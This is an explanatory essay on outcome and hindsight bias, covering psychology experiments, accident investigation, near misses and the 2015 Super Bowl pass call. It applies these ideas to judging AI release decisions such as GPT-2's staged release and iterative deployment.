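# Outcome bias in judging AI risk decisions and AI incidents

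## The experiments on outcome bias, 1975 to 1991

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of its result, when the result gives no information about what the decision maker knew. Psychologists have studied it mostly through short stories about surgery and gambling. The same bias arises whenever people judge a risky choice afterwards, such as a company's decision to release an AI system.

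The best-known story is in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). A 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up work he enjoyed because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the story, and the man dies in another. Readers rated the physician's decision on a scale from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and -0.05 when he died.

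The physician knew the same things in both versions, and the reader also knows that the risk was 8% whatever the outcome. People have long objected to judging decisions by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey open with a passage from 1662 in which the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld complains that people confuse misfortune with guilt. They also quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards, who says a decision "is therefore a bet" and should be judged on the stakes and the odds.

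### Two routes from a result to a verdict

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning a result, how likely that result looked beforehand. It often occurs together with outcome bias but is a different error, because outcome bias affects judgments of a choice's quality rather than of a probability. Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) reported the founding experiments on hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

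Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, a different one for each group, so three of those groups read something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage. On average, students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six of these comparisons with four endings each. In all 24 cases, students rated an outcome as more probable when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

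The ending also changed which facts looked important. One sentence in the account said the British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Instructions to disregard the ending did little. When Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, knowing the ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. The increase was 8.7 points when another class tried to guess the answers of students who had never learned the ending. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at these experiments, describes the danger as a form of overconfidence, because people who find no surprises in the past are poorly prepared for future ones.

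Attempts to replicate the 1975 result have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. It found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the ending, and a pooled effect of only 0.12. The size of the bias in this task is therefore unsettled, but the case for outcome bias does not depend on it.

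A result can affect a verdict in two ways. It can change the judge's estimate of the probability. After the patient dies, death seems likelier than it did before, so the decision to operate seems reckless. The result can also affect the verdict directly, when the judge fully accepts that the risk of death was 8% and still thinks worse of the physician. There is good evidence for the effect through probability. In ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found that a harmful result made the harm seem more probable in retrospect, and that people consequently attributed more negligence and blame. Baron and Hershey wanted to isolate the direct effect, so they stated the probabilities in the surgical stories and told readers that the decision maker knew nothing else that mattered.

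### Twenty students, a roulette wheel and a mystery deck

The bypass ratings come from the first of five experiments, which had only 20 subjects, all undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. Each read 15 medical cases, with the matched versions placed as far apart as possible. Across the seven matched pairs, the successful version scored 0.70 higher on average. Subjects rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably narrowed the gap.

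The gap also appeared, though smaller, when the patient made the choice himself (1.00 after success and 0.75 after death in the bypass case), which suggests that subjects were not only taking a death as a sign of poor surgical skill. Baron and Hershey tested this more thoroughly in a later experiment with 29 subjects, specifying that the physician never carried out the procedure and had no say in who did. Subjects still rated the decisions higher after good results, by 2.9 points on a scale from -30 to 30. They also predicted that the physician would be more competent in future, by 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These effects are small, but they matter because the competence ratings were supposed to help imaginary future patients choose a doctor.

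Gambles leave even less room for hidden knowledge. In the third experiment, 40 students judged choices whose results depended on the spin of a fair roulette wheel. In one story, a man visiting a property development can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On the same 61-point scale, his choice to gamble averaged 7.5 when he won and -6.5 when he lost. When he took the sure $200, students rated his choice 9.3 if he then learned that the gamble would have paid $300 and 15.1 if he learned that it would have paid nothing, even though he received $200 in both cases. Over four sets of such gambles, the result of the option taken moved ratings by 9.9 points and the result of the option not taken moved them by 5.0.

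All of these subjects saw matched cases, and the pairing itself could have suggested to them that the outcome ought to count. In the fifth experiment, none of the 111 subjects, who were students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making, saw two cases that differed only in their result. Each imagined a fellow student choosing a deck of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each and a black card nothing. One deck was ordinary, with 26 red cards and 26 black. The other was a "mystery deck" whose mix nobody knew. The fellow student drew from one deck, put the card back, and then drew from the other, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after reading this, subjects said whether they would let the student make two more choices for them, at prices from receiving $5 to paying $5.

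A red card from the mystery deck is evidence that the deck is rich in red. If every mix was equally likely at the start, one red card raises the chance of red on the next draw from a half to about two thirds, and one black card lowers it to about one third. The chance with the ordinary deck stays at a half. The student who won on the mystery deck and the student who lost on it both switched to the ordinary deck. Only the loser was right to switch, because the winner had a better chance of drawing red by staying.

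Subjects still trusted the loser less. After the win, 13 became more willing to hand over the next choices and 1 became less willing. After the loss, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. The pattern was similar when neither student could learn anything from the opening draw because the ordinary deck came first: 5 became more willing and none less after a win, while 2 became more willing and 8 less after a loss. The bias appeared among the 44 subjects who changed their answers. The other 67 did not change theirs, and many subjects wrote that the whole thing was luck.

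Most subjects would have said that the result should not affect their ratings. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight people in the first experiment whether they should have taken it into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored it, yet each of those four had rated successes higher than failures, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. In the experiment on competence, the analysis used only ratings from people who said the result should not count for that rating, and it still found outcome bias. The few who defended using the result gave various reasons. One thought a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", which treats luck as a personal trait.

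The main explanation Baron and Hershey proposed for why people judge decisions by their outcomes, even when they think they should not, was attention. On this account, a patient's death makes the risk of death a more vivid argument against operating, and it stays vivid when the judge tries to think back to the moment of choice. To test this, they had 41 students rate both the decisions and the importance of each argument for and against them. If attention is the cause, a good outcome should make the favourable arguments seem more important. This happened for surgery that a physician had chosen, but not for surgery that the patient had chosen or for decisions about a cancer test, although outcome bias appeared in all three. In the gambles, the importance ratings fitted the theory for the option taken but not for the option not taken. Baron and Hershey said they could not explain the discrepancy,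 and concluded that attention accounts for part of the bias at most. They also suspected that people learn a sound rule of thumb, that bad results tend to come from bad decisions, and then apply it where it does not help.

### When a result is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its result is often a sound rule of thumb, and Baron and Hershey specified when it applies. A result is fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. Someone who hears only that a space shuttle has been lost can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody made a bad decision. The result matters even more when decision makers have a motive to mislead their judges about what they knew, because it may be the only evidence they cannot distort.

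A result is also useful when similar decisions recur and the odds are uncertain. Each draw from the mystery deck helps the student predict the next one, unlike draws from an ordinary deck, whose odds are already known. The student can use this information in later decisions, but it doesn't change how good the first choice was.

Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish people more severely when the consequences are worse, partly because the severity of the harm is a clue to negligence and partly because a simple rule sets a clear precedent. They therefore asked subjects about the "quality of thinking" behind a decision and avoided the word "responsibility", which earlier studies had used, to keep judgments of the decision separate from blame and punishment.

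Researchers disagreed about how far the exception reaches. Hershey and Baron later criticised research on judgment by outcomes for failing to establish that such judgment is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic form of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if A then B" and "B" to "A". Lipshitz added that one can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether they are wrong to do so. That seems right, but the charge of fallacy is weaker, because inferring the quality of a decision from its result is valid probabilistic reasoning as long as sound decisions turn out well more often than unsound ones.

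An outsider can learn a good deal about a decision from a rare disaster, but almost nothing from one uneventful success. Suppose that half of a hospital's decisions to operate are sound, that 8% of patients die after a sound decision and 16% after an unsound one, and that the outsider knows nothing else. If a patient dies, the probability that the decision was unsound rises from 50% to 67%. If the patient lives, the probability that it was sound rises only from 50% to 52%. Readers of the bypass story can't draw even the stronger of these inferences, because they already have the facts on which the physician acted.

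### Physicians judging physicians

Students reading about surgery have no training and nothing at stake. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested whether professionals do better, using 112 practising anesthesiologists. The researchers took 21 cases in which an anesthetic had gone wrong, covering eight recognised types of complication (US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summary). For each case they wrote a twin, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. The anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

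The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. In 15 of the 21 pairs, ratings were significantly harsher when the injury was more severe.

These are large differences, and they come from the kind of expert opinion hospitals rely on when they review care. By Baron and Hershey's standard, the study is slightly less well controlled than the card-deck cases, because a case summary cannot include everything the anesthetist knew. A reviewer might take a permanent injury as a sign of a lapse that the summary left out. That inference would be reasonable in principle, but it would still be a poor basis for ratings that differ this much when the descriptions of the care are identical.

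A series of seven surveys in Iowa, however, found little outcome bias among physicians. The surveys gave randomly chosen doctors short accounts of malpractice cases, with quotations from the expert witnesses on each side, and asked whether the patient should have been referred to a specialist. In some versions the researchers changed the patient's outcome, and in others the patient's initial symptoms. Changing the outcome barely affected the answers, while changing the symptoms affected them substantially, as it should. Leniency toward colleagues alone does not explain the answers, because in the three closed cases 47%, 78% and 88% of the primary care physicians said they would have made a different referral decision from the defendant's.

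The results may differ because the questions were different. "Was this care appropriate?" calls for an overall impression, which includes the injury, while "Should this patient have been referred?" concerns one act at one moment. The quotations from opposing experts probably also reduced the outcome effect by keeping arguments on both sides in view whatever the ending. These studies did not test either explanation directly, but the Iowa surveys show that a strong outcome effect does not always occur when doctors judge doctors.

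### The bypass case again, with 692 people

The 1988 experiment is often cited but had only 20 students, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran a preregistered replication of its four bypass versions with 692 participants recruited online. Each participant read only one version. The physician's decision was rated 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. For the patient's own decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations. Both effects are larger than in 1988, as one would expect when participants have no earlier answer to remember and repeat. Some of the increase may also have come from requiring participants to state correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they rated anything, which drew their attention to the result. No group read the story without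 learning the outcome, so the experiment cannot separate credit for success from blame for failure.

Other samples show a difference in the same direction. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* (2023) reports a gap of 0.73 standard deviations among 409 people. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, the physician's decision received an average rating of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after death. The dataset's materials list death rates of 8% and 2%, in the same order as the two outcomes. If the physician whose patient survived took the 8% risk and the one whose patient died took the 2% risk, participants rated the riskier decision higher.

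Most participants in the replication, unlike those in the 1988 study, thought they should take the outcome into account. Aiyer and colleagues asked them about this on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the group averages lay between 4.1 and 4.5. Nearly all of Baron and Hershey's students had said no to much the same question. The design may explain part of the difference, since the students had read both endings and could see that nothing else changed, while participants in the replication had read only one. The question also came after the rating, when people may have been defending what they had just done. Still, it is hard to say that most of these participants failed to follow their own standard, because they appear to believe that a physician's decision should be judged partly by how the operation went. Only 44 people said that the outcome should not count, and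 they too rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure, 1.71 against 0.96.

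## Accident investigation, near misses and poker, 1994 to 2018

Accident investigators nearly always know the outcome, since a bad outcome is usually the reason for the investigation. In the 1990s a group of researchers who studied pilots, anesthetists and power plant operators argued that this knowledge distorts what investigators find. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) noted that people typically attribute about 75% of critical incidents in large technical systems to human error. They argued that "human error" is a judgment people make afterwards, with the outcome in mind, rather than an objective finding.

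### How investigators arrive at "human error"

On their account, an investigator starts from the outcome and works backwards until reaching a person whose action now looks wrong. The investigator can almost always find one, because pilots, ship captains and nurses work close to whatever goes wrong. The search tends to stop there, because going further would mean reconstructing what the operator noticed and thought, which is difficult. Because the systems these operators work in rarely fail, people also come to regard them as safe by design, so a failure seems to be the operator's fault.

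Dekker's *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* describes an airliner that crashed on a golf course short of a runway in India. Its automation was in "open descent mode", in which the aircraft controls its speed by pitching its nose up or down rather than through the engines. The crew ended up too low and could not recover in time. The manufacturer said the crew "should have known" which mode they were in. In hindsight, the mode was the critical fact, but during the approach it was one of many things the crew could have been paying attention to.

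Dekker compares such a sequence of events to a winding tunnel. An outsider looking back sees the whole tunnel and where it leads, while the people inside see only what is around them. In hindsight, the moments when the crew could have avoided disaster become what Dekker calls "a simple, linear series of obvious options".

Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, identify three assumptions that reviewers make once they know the outcome. The first is that people who show knowledge in one setting, such as an exam, will recall it in every other. The second is that if information was physically available, its importance was obvious. The third is that the goal that turned out to matter most should have come first at the time. After a patient dies, for example, it seems clear that the doctors should have delayed surgery to investigate a hint of trouble, and reviewers easily overlook the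 pressures not to delay.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias both contribute here. Dekker adds that in complex work bad processes mostly lead to good outcomes. A rushed approach to a runway usually steadies in time and ends in a safe landing, so nobody investigates it. Cook similarly argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that everything a practitioner does is a gamble, because the result is uncertain. After an accident, people recognise that the action was a gamble and call it a poor one, but they seldom notice that successful actions were gambles too.

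### Rebuilding what people saw

Dekker's remedy is to reconstruct the situation from inside the tunnel, in five steps:

1. Lay out the events in order of time and place, in the language of the trade. "The pilot pressed this switch" is acceptable at this stage, but "the pilot lost awareness" is not.
2. Divide the sequence into episodes, such as taxiing and takeoff.
3. For each episode, establish what the machinery was doing and what information about it was available to the people there.
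4. Work out what those people actually noticed, using what they knew and what they were trying to do, until their actions make sense.
5. Only then connect the reconstruction to general ideas about human performance, showing the evidence for each connection so that others can check it.

The fourth step takes the most work. It rests on what Dekker calls the local rationality principle, that people do reasonable things given their knowledge, goals and limited attention. One of Dekker's cases is a VIP jet that pitched violently during descent, killing seven passengers who were not wearing seatbelts. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had "ignored" a warning light for the pitch control system, but the light had been on for four months of ordinary flying. No checklist covered it, and no manual told pilots to slow to below 260 knots, which would have prevented the oscillations. Replacing the pilots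 would have left the next crew with the same warning light and no better instructions.

An older case suggests that this approach can produce better remedies. In 1947, investigations of US military crashes blamed pilot error because other pilots flew the same aircraft without trouble. As Woods and Cook recount, the psychologists Fitts and Jones studied how pilots used their cockpits and found that pilots often misread certain instruments or operated the wrong control, especially when busy. The layout of the displays and controls made these mistakes predictable, and redesigning it improved pilots' performance.

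A reconstruction explains a decision, but a reviewer may also have to judge whether the decision was good. Woods and colleagues show why written procedures are a weak standard for that judgment. In a flight simulator study, researchers underfilled a fuel tank whose gauge was out of order, expecting each crew to lose an engine by following standard fuel management. One flight engineer, worried about the gauge, chose a non-standard arrangement, which was an error under the written procedures but avoided all the trouble the researchers had planned.

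Woods and colleagues preferred to compare a decision with what similar practitioners would have done. These "neutral observers" consider the situation at successive points in the incident and say what they think is happening, what could happen next and what they would do. The actual decision was reasonable if it falls within the range of their answers. Woods and colleagues warn that knowing the outcome may alter the observers' judgment, so the exercise has to be an outcome-blind review, in which people judge a decision from the record of what was known, without being told the result.

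The main argument for withholding the outcome from reviewers is that milder measures fail. Fischhoff's instructions to disregard the outcome had little effect, and in later experiments that Woods and colleagues surveyed, warning people about hindsight bias did not work either. Convincing people that the outcome information was false did work, but this is hardly possible with investigators who know that a crash happened. The most successful practical method was to have people explain how each of the other possible outcomes could have happened, or list reasons for and against each one. These findings come from experiments on judgment, and applying them to accident inquiries is an inference. Even when reviewers are not told the outcome, they will guess that it was bad because the case was sent to them. Including decisions that turned out well would help.

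Outcome-blind review needs a record unaffected by knowledge of the outcome, ideally one the decision maker wrote beforehand, setting out the options, the expected odds and the reasons for the choice. The evidence for such records is indirect. Woods and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Fischhoff and Beyth in which people who had learned an outcome misremembered what they had known before it. This suggests that interviews after an accident are a poor substitute for notes made earlier, even when everyone is honest. Written records can also mislead, because people who expect to be judged by them may leave out their doubts.

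### Does this excuse bad decisions?

An investigator who must keep working until every action makes sense can still conclude that someone decided badly. A physician who never looks at a test result already in the file has decided badly whether or not the patient recovers. Dekker's claim that decisions are bad or wrong "only from hindsight" therefore goes too far. Woods and colleagues are more careful. They accept that some actions are "clearly erroneous" and ask only that critics state the standard they are applying. In their view, a reviewer still has to find out how a competent person came to make the error, because otherwise the usual response is to blame and retrain that person while the cause remains.

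Dekker's own cases show that a decision can be criticised without relying on hindsight. In one, a Boeing 747 crashed while trying to take off in a typhoon from a runway that was under construction but still had the lights and markings of a working one. Pilots had complained about the danger for years, saying the airport authorities were "setting a trap for a dark and stormy night". The head of the country's aviation administration blamed human error. But the authorities had been warned before the crash, while the crew that night had only the lights in front of them to go by.

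Even this criticism needs care, because airports receive many complaints and the one that preceded a crash is easy to pick out afterwards. To judge the authorities fairly, we would need to know how many equally serious complaints they had received about hazards that never hurt anyone. Woods and colleagues recognize this difficulty. Their book opens with a parable in which "enlightened people" move the blame for an explosion from an operator to the managers and designers. The managers and designers protest that they did not know what the consequences would be, and the enlightened people have no good reply.

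### Managers who were lucky

A risky decision that turns out well usually doesn't prompt an inquiry, as an accident can, so a bad decision can be mistaken for a good one. This mistake is most dangerous after a near miss, an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss in which luck prevented failure, or a failure. The manager's ratings were similar after a near miss and a success, but significantly different after a failure. Because participants judged the near miss much like a success, their ratings gave neither the manager nor the organisation a reason to change anything.

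A second set of studies examined how near misses affect the next decision. In one experiment, two groups saw the same failure data. According to Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary material, the only difference was that one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that rational learning did not account for the results. Surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is less dangerous than it looked, so a rational person would lower the estimated probability of disaster. Participants, however, felt safer without necessarily lowering the probability they assigned to failure. Readers of the bypass story could likewise accept the stated risk and still think worse of the physician. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of risk comes from quick associations, while the probability estimate comes from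 applying rules. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, Kirshner (2021) gives the related explanation that people neglect the general rate of failure because they give too much weight to the details of the case before them.

A near miss can be a reason to raise the estimated chance of disaster. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be mild or severe. If it is mild, each exposure brings a 5% chance of disaster and a 15% chance of a near miss. If it is severe, the chances are 20% and 60%. Before any exposure, the chance of disaster is 12.5%. Someone who learns only that no disaster occurred should lower the estimate for the next exposure slightly, to about 12%, but should raise it to 17% on learning that there was a near miss, because near misses are much more common when the hazard is severe. The numbers are invented, but a near miss raises the estimate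 whenever near misses and disasters have common causes.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people's reactions to a near miss depend on how they interpret it. When people saw it as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the danger of later situations and took fewer precautions. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect reversed and they took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of real experience of such hazards.

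People can accurately describe a near miss as a danger avoided or as a disaster that almost happened, and which view they adopt depends partly on how others report it. "The storm missed the town" and "the storm turned away ten miles from the town" could describe the same night, but the first is more comforting. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, says that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and calls the research on this "unequivocal."

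However, people can take a near miss seriously without learning from it. Dekker describes a Boeing 747, known as Oscar November, that narrowly missed a building in thick fog and landed safely on its next attempt. The headwind was stronger than forecast, the autopilot was old and had given trouble before, two of the three crew members were ill, and the airline had waived a qualification that the co-pilot lacked for that approach. Everyone recognised that a disaster had almost happened, but the response was to put the captain on criminal trial, and the pressures on other crews stayed the same. The captain was fined and demoted, and later killed himself.

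### "Resulting" and the Super Bowl pass

*Thinking in Bets* (Duke, 2018) brought the idea to a much wider public. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who had also studied cognitive psychology, took the word "resulting" from poker, where it means judging a decision by its result. Experienced players had warned her not to change strategy just because a few hands turned out badly.

Duke's main example is the end of the 2015 Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. The Seattle Seahawks were four points behind with 26 seconds left and the ball one yard from the goal line. They had three attempts left to score a touchdown, which would put them ahead. Almost everyone expected the coach, Pete Carroll, to call a running play for Marshawn Lynch, one of the best runners in the league. Carroll called a pass instead. A New England defender, Malcolm Butler, caught it, and Seattle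 lost. Newspapers described Carroll's decision as the worst call in Super Bowl history.

Duke argues that the critics were resulting. Teams had thrown 66 passes from the one-yard line that season without an interception, and over the previous 15 seasons the interception rate there was about 2%. Duke suggests that if the pass had won the game, the press would have praised it as a brilliant surprise. An earlier call in the same game supports this. With six seconds left in the first half, Carroll passed up a safe field goal to try for a touchdown, and the television announcers objected. The Conversation's *Worst coaching call ever?* (2015) notes that after the gamble worked, the call was considered "gutsy". The psychologist who wrote the article admits that he called the final pass the stupidest coaching decision he could recall, before he thought it over the next morning.

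It does not follow that the pass was the right choice. The best argument for it concerns the clock. An incomplete pass stops the clock, while after a failed run Seattle would have had to use its only timeout. Anderson (2026), in *Should the Seahawks Have Run?*, put this into a simple model. A run scores 60% of the time, fails without losing the ball 35% of the time and ends in a fumble 5% of the time. A pass scores 45% of the time, falls incomplete 40%, ends with the quarterback tackled 10% and is intercepted 5%. After an incomplete pass Seattle still has an 81% chance of scoring on its later attempts, but after a failed run or a tackle the chance is only 69%. The overall chances are then:

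- Run: 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.69 = 84.15%
- Pass: 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.69 = 84.30%

This is practically a tie, and Anderson chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from data. Anderson says that running becomes better once the interception rate passes 7% or 8%, but in the model's results the switch comes at about 5.3%. With Duke's figure of 2%, passing leads by about 1.6 percentage points. Whether passing was the better call therefore depends on how risky this particular pass was. Goldner (2015), in *There Was a 3.1% Chance of an Interception*, also used 15 seasons of plays, found a higher rate than Duke's and judged the call less than ideal but not that bad. These averages cover every sort of pass, and a critic at The Final Wager objected that Carroll's play sent the ball into "an area stocked with defenders".

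Several economists defended the pass as a way of keeping the opponent guessing, but Pragmatic Capitalism's *Game Theory Cannot Rationalize Seattle's Super Bowl Loss* objected that Carroll had given a different explanation. New England had sent in big players to stop a run, so Carroll wanted, as quoted in The Week's *Seahawks coach Pete Carroll explains his terrible, game-losing final play call*, "to kind of waste that play" and then run on the next two attempts if necessary. The objection to the economists is fair, because even a good argument cannot show that Carroll reasoned well if he never considered it. It is weaker against the argument about the clock, which is close to what Carroll said. Princeton CITP's *In Partial Defense of the Seahawks' Play Calling* probably gives the most defensible verdict, calling the choice reasonable without claiming that it was right. Duke calls it "a good-quality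 decision", which is more than the numbers establish.

Duke's main contribution is a memorable name for the error and a way for people to notice it in themselves, rather than a new finding. Duke asks executives to describe their best and worst decisions of the past year, and reports that they always describe their best and worst results. One chief executive named the firing of his company's president, because sales had since fallen and two replacements had disappointed. When questioned, he described a careful process in which the company had compared itself with its competitors, hired a coach for the president and considered splitting the job. The other executives agreed that the decision had been reasonable, but he had already begun to decide differently because of how it turned out. Duke also applies the point to good results: no sober person thinks that getting home safely shows that driving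 drunk was a good decision.

The exercise is weaker evidence than Duke suggests. If good decisions turn out well more often than bad ones, most people's best decision of the year should have had a good result, even if they judged it perfectly. The chief executive's story is limited too, because the group heard only his own account, after the fact, of how carefully he had acted. Poker also makes the lesson look simpler than it is. A player knows what cards are in the deck and can play thousands of hands, so one lost hand is very little evidence about the strategy. A company that replaces its president has no such known odds, so a bad result gives it some information, as a black card from the mystery deck did.

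## AI releases and warnings judged by their results, 2019 to 2026

A company that releases a new AI model also faces unknown odds, and it learns something about them from what happens afterwards. OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example, and people still disagree about whether the company's caution was justified. OpenAI feared that others would use the model to write convincing misinformation, so it began with a small version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and released larger ones over nine months. OpenAI called this "staged release". *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the term then meant releasing a weaker version first and using the time before the full release to look for problems.

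### The argument over GPT-2

Many academic researchers objected at the time. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that critics called the fears overblown or disingenuous, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI itself had called the decision "an experiment" and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). *How to Share Dangerous AI* summarises OpenAI's later report on what it had learned. The company's research partners had confirmed that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect, but OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions available so far. It then released the full model.

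In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a new account of the company's caution over GPT‑2. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person, to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, safety lessons come from treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said was "the approach we took for GPT‑2". The blogger thezvi quotes an earlier wording, "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI now expects gradual progress and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

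Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. "The model was released incrementally, with lessons shared at each step," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, and "Many security experts at the time thanked us for this caution." He said none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump. Brundage was defending his own work, as Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* notes that he helped devise the release strategy. But his arguments concern what people knew and did in 2019, so they would be just as good or bad if GPT-2 had caused harm. He also worried about later decisions, because he thought the passage implied that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them".

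OpenAI's passage is not a plain case of outcome bias, because people could judge the model's apparent power in 2019, and the critics did so without knowing the result. But OpenAI offers no evidence from 2019 that GPT-2 looked weak, and its partners' findings that year suggest the model looked quite capable of producing misinformation. Waiting also meant a delay of only nine months, whereas a company cannot take back the copies of a model it has published. The staged release looks reasonable given what OpenAI knew at the time. thezvi reaches a similar view, writing that the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight".

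Jack Clark, an OpenAI researcher in 2019 who later moved to Anthropic, drew a different lesson from the episode. In an essay that Willison (2024) discusses in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark compares AI risks to financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. In a longer extract in *gpt2 five years on*, he is wary of policies that rest on "a very confident risk model" but still supports the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI's capabilities and effects. Clark uses the result fairly, because GPT-2's harmlessness is some evidence about how well people can time such risks, and he applies that evidence to later proposals.

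### What ten quiet releases show

There is a strong case for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and using what happens to decide the next step. The public tries things that laboratory testers don't think of. OpenAI argues that theory alone cannot predict every problem, that real use reveals how people misuse a system, and that gradual releases give society time to adapt. Each release also brings failed attacks, odd behaviour and minor harms, and a company that records them can learn from near misses without waiting for a catastrophe. A flaw usually does less damage in a weak model than in a powerful one, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off. A company that kept its models in the laboratory until they were very powerful would not learn how the public uses them until mistakes could do the most damage.

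A run of releases without a disaster is much weaker evidence. Suppose that a company's release policy carries either a 1% or a 10% chance of disaster each time, and that an observer starts out thinking these equally likely. An uneventful release has a probability of 99% in one case and 90% in the other, so it favours the lower risk by 1.1 to 1. The evidence then adds up as follows:

- Ten uneventful releases: 0.99¹⁰ / 0.90¹⁰ = 0.904 / 0.349, or about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the 1% risk
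- One disaster: 0.10 / 0.01, or 10 to 1 in favour of the 10% risk

After ten releases without a disaster, the observer should still put a 28% probability on the risk being 10% per release. The estimated chance of disaster at the next release has fallen only from 5.5% to 3.5%. A company with the riskier policy would get through all ten releases without a disaster 35% of the time. It takes about 24 disaster-free releases to offset the evidence from one disaster.

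The calculation assumes the releases are independent and the risk stays constant. Ten models that share the same safeguards are not really ten separate tests, because no skilled attacker may yet have tried to get past them. Assuming constant risk is a bigger problem, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles with every release. Seven harmless releases would favour a constant risk of 1% over this doubling risk by only 1.06 to 1, but the eighth release would carry a risk of 12.8% instead of 1%. The problem would be worse if the risk rose sharply at a threshold. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a critique of an earlier statement by the company, considers the view that AI does not become dangerous "until some specific point". If so, harmless releases below that point would be almost no evidence about what happens above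 it.

OpenAI partly accepts this, describing what it learns from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In its earlier statement, *planning for agi and beyond*, OpenAI says it would change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them minor, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from earlier ones. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI objects that the company's plan for preventing a catastrophe relies on unproven assumptions. thezvi supports iterative deployment for now, provided that companies also use it "to figure out when to stop".

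Much of this disagreement is about whether small problems will show up before large ones. If they do, iterative deployment gives companies time to react. But a good record is little protection if one new model can bring a serious danger that its predecessors showed no sign of.

### Getting used to risk

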